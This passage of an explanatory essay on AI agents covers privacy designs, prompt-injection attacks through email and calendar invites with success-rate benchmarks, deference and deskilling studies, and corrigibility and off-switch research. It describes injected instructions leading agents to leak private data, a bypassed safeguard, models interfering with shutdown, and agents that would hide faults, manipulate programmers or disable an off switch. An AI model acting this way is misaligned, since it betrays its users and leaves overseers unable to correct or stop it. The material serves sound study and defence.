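- Between the agent and the outside world, it would let the agent keep a full profile but limit what it passed on. The agent could also use a new pseudonym for each transaction, which would make it harder for anyone to link the flowers to, say, a concert ticket.

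A filter next to the user leaves the agent with less information to work with. If the filter is instead on the far side of the agent, everything about the user is still in one place, and the filter offers no protection if the company that runs the agent misuses it.

Borking and colleagues therefore added other safeguards. Independent experts would certify how an agent worked, a log would show the user which data the agent had disclosed, and agents would have to prove their identity to one another. The log would have to be built into the agent, because an external filter could record only what went in and out.

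Borking and colleagues acknowledged that a user who wanted strong protection could not let the agent move between computers or copy itself, and could not rent one from a provider. The agent would also be expensive, perform less well and work on only one computer system. These limits ruled out much of what General Magic was promoting. Borking and colleagues suggested that people who could not afford a protected agent could use a network of certified computers, which would deal with strangers' agents for them, possibly for a subscription fee. That would help, but users would have to trust another organization.

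The International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications' *Common Position on Intelligent Software Agents* (1999) appeared the same month and defined an agent in almost the same words. In *EU Project PISA*, van der Putten (2001) announced a European project to develop privacy-protecting agents for electronic markets.

### Whether an agent can trespass

Early legal analysis focused on mobile agents, which might enter computers where nobody wanted them. *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (Wobbrock, 1998), a Stanford honours thesis, applied existing American privacy law to these agents.

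The law of intrusion covers prying into something its owner means to keep private, even if the intruder never publishes it. Wobbrock thought an agent would meet this test if it wandered into a restricted computer containing confidential data. A claim for public disclosure is harder to win, because the disclosure must be public, the facts must have been private, and a reasonable person must find their publication offensive. Wobbrock suggested that someone might sue if one agent told another about its user's credit, but a message between two programs would hardly be public.

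A defendant could argue that the owner of a networked computer had implicitly agreed to visits. Wobbrock saw that the owner could use a similar argument against the visitor. A shopping agent might arrive carrying its user's credentials and the prices other shops had offered. It was unclear whether the owner would be intruding by reading this information, since the agent was running on the owner's machine.

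Entering a government computer without authorization could also be a crime. Wobbrock left the courts to decide whether the user or the designer should be held responsible for what an agent did. That question was still unresolved in 2026, when Australia set up its taskforce on the Medicare breach. Damages can compensate people for a disclosure but cannot make the information private again.

### Mail that an agent obeys

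The hostile message that Norman imagined had to carry a program, and a cautious recipient could refuse to run the program. Prompt injection can be done with text alone, because the recipient's own agent reads the text and may act on it.

A conventional mail filter, which might compare the sender's address with a list, handles the message as data and has its instructions in a separate program. A language model receives the user's request and the mail together as one sequence of text, and it has learned to follow instructions expressed in ordinary language. Developers train models to give priority to the user, but this learned tendency can fail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* explains that an agent asked to summarize a message may therefore also carry out a request it finds there.

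An agent can recognize such a request and still mishandle it. TechRadar describes tests in which the security firm Salt Labs sent Manus, a commercial agent, mail containing hidden instructions. Manus warned the user that a message was malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had already been trying to follow the instructions when a separate safeguard interrupted it. They later bypassed that safeguard through a flaw that has since been fixed.

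Prompt injection is most dangerous to privacy when an agent has private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes theft much harder. An agent that cannot send information out may still be fooled, but the attacker receives no data. Strangers cannot give instructions to an agent that reads only what its user wrote.

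An ordinary mail assistant has all three, and so can a calendar. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports a flaw that let an outsider obtain details of a user's private meetings through Google's assistant. The calendar contained private appointments, accepted invitations from strangers and, in many companies, showed new entries to other people. The user received a harmless answer and had no reason to suspect a leak. Google fixed the flaw after the security firm Miggo reported it.

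*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their users.

### How often the attacks succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 simulated situations. The attackers generally had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final answer. In one situation, the agent was checking for urgent mail, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave the message out of its summary.

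About 3 per cent of the 272,000 attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted these attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because the contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, whereas a criminal can send the best message to many people. Even if that message worked only 0.5 per cent of the time, sending it to 10,000 similar assistants would produce about 50 successes.

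Some newer models resist much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from July for a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

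On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent. Its rate was less than half its predecessor's, while GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than the model before it.

An agent's setting can matter as much as its model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1 per cent. A customer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model use a graphical interface.

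Opus 5 has since done far better in browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. But 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low rate of failure. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never solve prompt injection completely.

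Training a model better may protect its user without making the agent less convenient, but other defences limit what an agent can do. An agent that reads mail only from known senders will miss a new customer's enquiry, and one that can't send anything can't answer it. Requiring approval for risky actions lets the agent read and answer the enquiry, but in Waghmare and Sufi's tests it often interrupted the user.

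### Access to everything at once

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued in March 2025 that the access agents need breaks down the separation between applications. She imagined an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, puts the date in the calendar and messages the user's friends. It would need to control the browser, use a credit card, read the calendar and open Signal.

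Borking and colleagues had also used concert tickets as an example, worrying that the seller would connect a fan's home address with a taste in music and pass both on to other companies. Whittaker worried about the phone itself. Its operating system normally prevents one application from reading another's data, and an agent that works across all of them has to get past that barrier. Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but not from an agent that is allowed to read the recipient's screen. Whittaker also expected the data to go to a company's servers, because a powerful enough model would not run on a phone.

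Many people already grant much of this access. In a 2026 survey by the investment firm Menlo, cited by TechRadar, 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email, 31 per cent to messaging apps and 27 per cent to calendars. Fewer had given access to health apps (23 per cent) and financial accounts (20 per cent). But an email account often contains medical letters and bank statements, and may let whoever controls it reset the passwords to other accounts.

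Developers have two main replies to Whittaker. One is to process data on the user's own device, so that the company never receives it. The Identity Protector would have served roughly the same purpose between a user and a rented agent. On-device processing answers the objection about servers, at least for tasks that a smaller model can manage. But it does not prevent prompt injection, because injected instructions can still make an agent that runs entirely on a phone send the user's private mail to a stranger.

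The other reply is to give agents narrower permissions. For the concert, the agent needs to know which evenings are free but not whom the user is meeting on the others. The user could let it make one payment of up to $150 without seeing the card number, and message three friends without reading earlier conversations with them. An attacker who took over this agent would get very little.

Narrow permissions are the better answer to Whittaker, but they work only if calendars, banks and messaging apps offer them and somebody chooses them for each task. If the agent asks the user every time, the user may just agree, as Yan's participants often did. A user who tires of the questions can give the agent permanent access to everything, which is the situation Whittaker described.

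### What no filter can hide

A good design can keep Mr Jones's opinion of his mother-in-law from the florist. It can also prevent the company that supplies his agent from keeping a copy of his profile, and greatly reduce the chance that a stranger could extract it by email. The errand does not require any of them to have this information.

The agent needs access to any information Mr Jones wants it to take into account. To spend less on flowers for people he dislikes, it needs some record of who they are. He can store that record on his own computer and delete it afterwards, withhold it and accept a bouquet of average size, or choose the flowers himself.

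Some of the information is not the user's to give. The agent has Mrs Smith's address and information about her allergies, although she has delegated nothing to it. A mail agent also reads what other people wrote to its user, and they may not know it exists. Asking the user for consent does not solve this, because the user cannot consent for them. A designer can limit how long the agent keeps such information and where it sends it, but the agent still has to read letters in order to answer them.

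An agent's actions can also reveal what it was told. Suppose the filter works perfectly and Mrs Smith's agent learns nothing from Mr Jones's profile. If his agent takes his feelings about her into account and orders the smallest bouquet in the shop, she can still infer those feelings from the bouquet.

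## Whether delegation costs people skill and judgement

Mr Jones can keep his opinion of his mother-in-law private by choosing the flowers himself, but that option is less useful if years of leaving such errands to an agent have made him bad at them. Lanier raised a similar fear in 1995, arguing that people would defer to agents and gradually limit themselves to suit the agents. His full argument is hard to test, but researchers can check whether people defer to a program they think is smart, lose skill at the tasks they delegate and narrow their choices to what the program offers.

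### Deferring to wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people's deference to a chatbot using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles each. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

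People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answers were right and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 14-point drop in accuracy is better evidence of deference to the chatbot than how often participants gave its answer, because the drop comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer about 80 per cent of the time, but many people would have given that tempting answer anyway, so the figure overstates deference.

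People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but usually only if they find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the right model did no better than the wrong one, persuading them 38 per cent of the time compared with 48 per cent. Real users often get no feedback. For example, someone who lets an agent choose their insurance may never learn that another policy would have been better.

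Deference also depends on how much people care about the answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice 20 per cent of the time, and 42 per cent of the time with a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when accuracy earned nothing, people with wrong AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them override the advice more often.

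Experts defer to software too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in diagnosis, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of the least experienced from 80 to 20 per cent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of software in clinical use, so the experiment does not show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals.

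Lanier argued that people defer to a program because they believe it is smart and autonomous. But in another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Jones and colleagues did find that people followed a language model more often than a human adviser (83 per cent compared with 65), but the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well.

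Doctors may also defer too little. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and Sánchez summarizes it. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The study had no comparison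 group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

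| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss, such as a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent for the experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss.

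Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with detection software later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

Beginners who delegate may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 17 per cent lower, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). The unassisted programmers had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their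 own.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that the scores varied greatly with how people had used the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
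| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the keenest learners may have asked the best questions. Still, the last row suggests that people can delegate work and learn from it if they spend a few more minutes studying the result.

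A larger study found a similar pattern. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people practise fractions with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning. In their second experiment, with 585 participants after exclusions, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 77 per cent. AI users who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so it could hardly have erased a skill people had held for years. More likely, the AI users had missed some practice or got used to quick answers.

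Evidence from schools also suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on the kind of help it gives. In a Stanford review of 52 causal studies, Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand new material. Education Week reported in November 2026 that students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

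### Noticing only what the program marks

Maes answered the fear of narrowed choice with a newspaper that highlighted recommended articles but left the others in view. A study of ten British breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also reviews, suggests that this may not be enough. The readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks, and could see the whole image both times. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they typically found 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it shows how people can overlook something in plain sight because a program has not marked it.

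It is harder to tell whether recommendations narrow people's tastes. If a music service plays mostly jazz to someone who then listens mostly to jazz, it may have narrowed that person's taste or merely recognized it. Researchers can't tell which from listening records alone. They would have to switch off recommendations for randomly chosen users and compare the range of music those users chose over several months with the range everyone else chose.

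Some people hand over much more personal choices. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

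In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and received the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. They appeared to use these scripts with few or no changes. This fits Lanier's fear that people would keep to what a program offers. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not compare the messages with what the users would have written themselves, or see whether the users' writing changed over time.

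### When a lost skill matters

Maes was happy to get worse at checking the fridge for milk. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if those people need it to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

Deferring to a program can also improve people's results. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot's right answers raised people's accuracy more than its wrong answers lowered it. Users scored 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. At those rates, a chatbot that was right only 36 per cent of the time would have left them with an average of about 46 per cent (0.36 × 71.0 + 0.64 × 31.5), roughly the same as people without it, and a more reliable one would have raised their average. But people usually get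 these puzzles wrong by themselves, so a program would have to be much more reliable to help with work that its users already do well. An average also leaves out how much harm each mistake does, as Maes's confidence figure did.

Doctors may also sometimes have to work without the software. If the software caused the drop in Poland, then in about six of every 100 colonoscopies done without it, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. In Norway, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they had no gain to offset even a small loss of skill.

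Checking a program's work sometimes requires the same skill that was delegated to it. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but as Sánchez points out, checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. General training about AI may not be enough. In one trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. Shen and Tamkin's results are worrying for the same reason, since programmers catch mistakes in AI-written code by debugging it.

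Not every user needs to be able to check everything. Maes never learned to repair her car because she could rely on a mechanic. But this works only if new mechanics keep learning the trade, and the studies of programmers suggest that beginners who delegate the most may learn the least.

### Losing a skill without feeling estranged

Norman expected agents to make people feel further alienated from technology. But people can lose a skill, or fail to learn one, without feeling alienated. Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's study enjoyed the programming tasks, although the assisted group learned less. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident with the chatbot. In Sharma and colleagues' feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

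The reverse also happens. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They could presumably still write their own messages, but they had come to feel that their words were somebody else's. This is closer to what Lanier feared than a lower quiz score is. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

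Polls on whether people feel in control of AI cannot show whether they have kept their skills, because the programmers who learned least might well have said they felt in control.

### What longer studies would have to show

Microsoft (2025) noted in a review of AI in classrooms that there were no long-term data on learning. Companies have plenty of records of how people use AI, but Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these don't show what people could do without it. Fan proposes linking such records, with users' consent, to tests the users take without AI. Researchers would also vary whether the AI supplied answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's work.

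To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test people before they started using AI, at intervals while they used it, and some months after they stopped. They would also need a comparison group without AI, because people forget things anyway. The loss would matter mainly in emergencies if the skill returned after a week of practice, but delegating would be much harder to reverse if it did not return.

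The tests should include unusual cases, where a program is most likely to need a person's help. They should also cover agents that do the whole job. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from these agents than from a chatbot, because users do not have to think about what to ask.

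## Whether the later debate on controllability concerns the same problem

Someone who has lost a skill to an agent can usually switch the agent off and practise again. A line of argument that began decades before the agents of the 1990s concerns machines that people could not switch off, or would not know they should switch off until it was too late. In a passage that *Irony with a Point* quotes, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control.

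### Wiener's fast and literal machines

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common reassurance that a machine must remain under people's control because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in.

One of Wiener's reasons was speed, since a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism can then come too late to matter. People need a way to stop the machine, and they also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they do not sense the position of their limbs. Norman made much the same complaint about autopilots, which he said gave the crew too little feedback.

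The other reason was that machines carry out their goals literally. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A learning machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the country. If people can't interrupt a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Weld and Etzioni's softbot, which frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

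Wiener doubted that better machines would solve this. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he argued, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His evidence was a checkers program at IBM that learned from its games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped the programmer's fully effective control.

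Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is "not a genie" and has no will. He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was right that his checkers program had only the goals he gave it. But Wiener's argument did not require a machine to have a will. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing what he programmed it to do. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he concedes with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", since a programmer who chooses a goal may not foresee everything that follows from it.

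Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on an early paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had largely refuted them (Samuel, 1981). He much preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger lay in machines embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The owner of the bottle factory is a good example of that. The two men disagreed about whether people would have time to correct such a mistake.

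Wiener thought people were partly to blame. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", which is close to the deference that Shaw and Nave later measured.

### Why a goal can be a reason to stay switched on

Samuel had allowed for subsidiary intentions, and nearly 50 years later the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to work out which ones to expect. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an advanced system may do harm even with a harmless goal, because some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. He called the tendencies to take these steps drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

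*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, uses the example of a robot built to play chess. If the robot chooses whatever action leads to the most chess, it will try to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. It will do this even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. It will also protect its goal from alteration, since it would play less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to play checkers. More computers and energy would also help it play. Omohundro expected barriers to do little good, because a system of this kind would treat a barrier as another problem to solve.

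Shoch and Hupp had designed the Xerox worm to keep itself running. Omohundro's claim was that persistence would appear without anyone designing it.

The argument applies only to a system that picks actions for their effect on the world and can represent its own shutdown as one of those effects. Maxims did neither, since it predicted what its user would do with a message. The Electric Elves' Friday did plan ahead, but its plans covered meetings and not its own shutdown. Omohundro thought that powerful systems would become goal-seeking in this way because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend its whole budget travelling in circles, and a self-improving system would have a reason to remove such faults.

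It is less clear how well this describes language models, which learn from text and feedback and contain no explicit statement of a goal. In experiments since 2025, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about whether this shows anything like a drive to survive.

### Making an agent that accepts correction

A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

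They then studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious approach is to give the agent its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then reward it for shutting down. It is difficult to choose the size of the reward.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 points if nobody presses the button, and there is an even chance that somebody will. The agent can influence the programmers, for example by hiding a fault or by misbehaving on purpose. Either trick takes effort that reduces the value of its work to 95, and moves the chance of a press to 10 or 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model in the paper:

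| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

With no reward for shutting down, the agent does best by hiding the fault. With a reward of 200, it does best by provoking a shutdown, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do so by deliberately causing harm. The agent leaves the programmers alone only in the middle row, where it gains as much from shutting down as from carrying on.

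An agent with this kind of indifference has no reason to give up even one point to repair the button if it breaks, so it fails the third requirement. Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their conditions.

They also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that would still benefit from deceiving its programmers would have a reason to search for a method the penalty did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They thought it better to build an agent that never had the incentive. This is a stricter standard than Weld and Etzioni's, whose planner left out any command that broke a constraint. The softbot could safely work that way because it could not look for loopholes.

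The more recent *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) reverses the problem by recommending that a system be given the goal of being shut down. If it escaped control, it would then shut itself down instead of seizing resources. The main difficulty, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that a system with this goal that can't shut itself down has a reason to frighten somebody into doing it.

### The off-switch game

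In 1951 Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined when a robot would let people switch it off. They concluded that the robot should try to benefit a person, be unsure what that person wants, and treat the person's use of the switch as evidence of what they want.

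In the game, the robot has three choices when considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the person, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has zero value. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot's action has a 0.6 probability of gaining the person 10 points and a 0.4 probability of losing them 20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone and defers to a person who never makes a mistake, that person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, which makes it the robot's best option.

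The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two choices:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Here *U* is the action's value to the person, π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and 𝔼 is the average over everything the robot considers possible. In the example, Δ = 6 − 0 = 6.

Now let the person make the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, stopping some good actions and allowing some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20, or 3.2, which is still the best choice. The result changes if the robot also becomes more confident that the action is good:

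| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the robot estimates that it would serve the person better by disabling the switch. With these payoffs and a 20 per cent error rate, it would defer only while it put the chance of a good outcome between about 33 and 89 per cent. Below that range it would switch itself off, and above that range it would act without deferring.

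People would sometimes want a machine to deny its user an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child one. But a robot that overrates its own judgement would treat many adults the same way.

The Elves' designers had made a similar calculation for Friday. The off-switch game adds the possibility that acting alone also removes the person's chance to object.

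Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out well or badly. This holds even if the robot is 99 per cent sure of the outcome, as long as the person makes no mistakes. Later papers extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found that the robot must be uncertain about what the person wants if it is to leave its switch alone.

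The result depends largely on the game's assumptions. The game has one decision, and the robot loses nothing by consulting the person. The person's choice is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the robot's goal is already the person's good, which Wiener thought people would find hard to specify.

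Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. People most need the off switch when the robot's estimate is wrong, but the wrong estimate can lead the robot to disable it. In the example above, suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent but a mistake in the robot's model puts it at 95. If the person errs 20 per cent of the time, the robot will disable its switch and act, and the person will lose 2 points on average. If the robot had deferred, the person would have gained 3.2.

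Soares and colleagues had raised the same objection with a grimmer example. A system that is uncertain how best to maximize people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would learn from people's reactions but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because its uncertainty would not include whether satisfaction is the right aim.

Uncertainty also has a drawback, because a robot that is too unsure of what its customer wants will keep proposing the wrong actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. Maes's users faced a mild form of this trade-off whenever they set the do-it threshold.

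### Whether control is impossible in principle

Some researchers think that no design can succeed. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final version 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem. Turing had proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose somebody wrote a perfect harm-checker, which could correctly determine whether running any given program would harm people. Take any program *T*, and build a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if *T* stops, so running the harm-checker on it would show whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program stops, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

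The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but it concerns a checker that works on every program anyone could write. An engineer has to check only one program, and can choose one that is easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people use their phones without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They argue that a superintelligence would be too general for such restrictions, since its input could be as complex as the state of the world. This judgement about usefulness is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

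In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned, and propose building systems from parts that engineers have proved safe. They require every system to stop after a limited number of steps, so one could in principle test it on every input, although inputs of only 100 bits would require about 10<sup>30</sup> tests. It takes less computation to pass each output through a "judge" program and replace anything it rejects with a default that it accepts. A mail agent's default might be to leave the message where it is.

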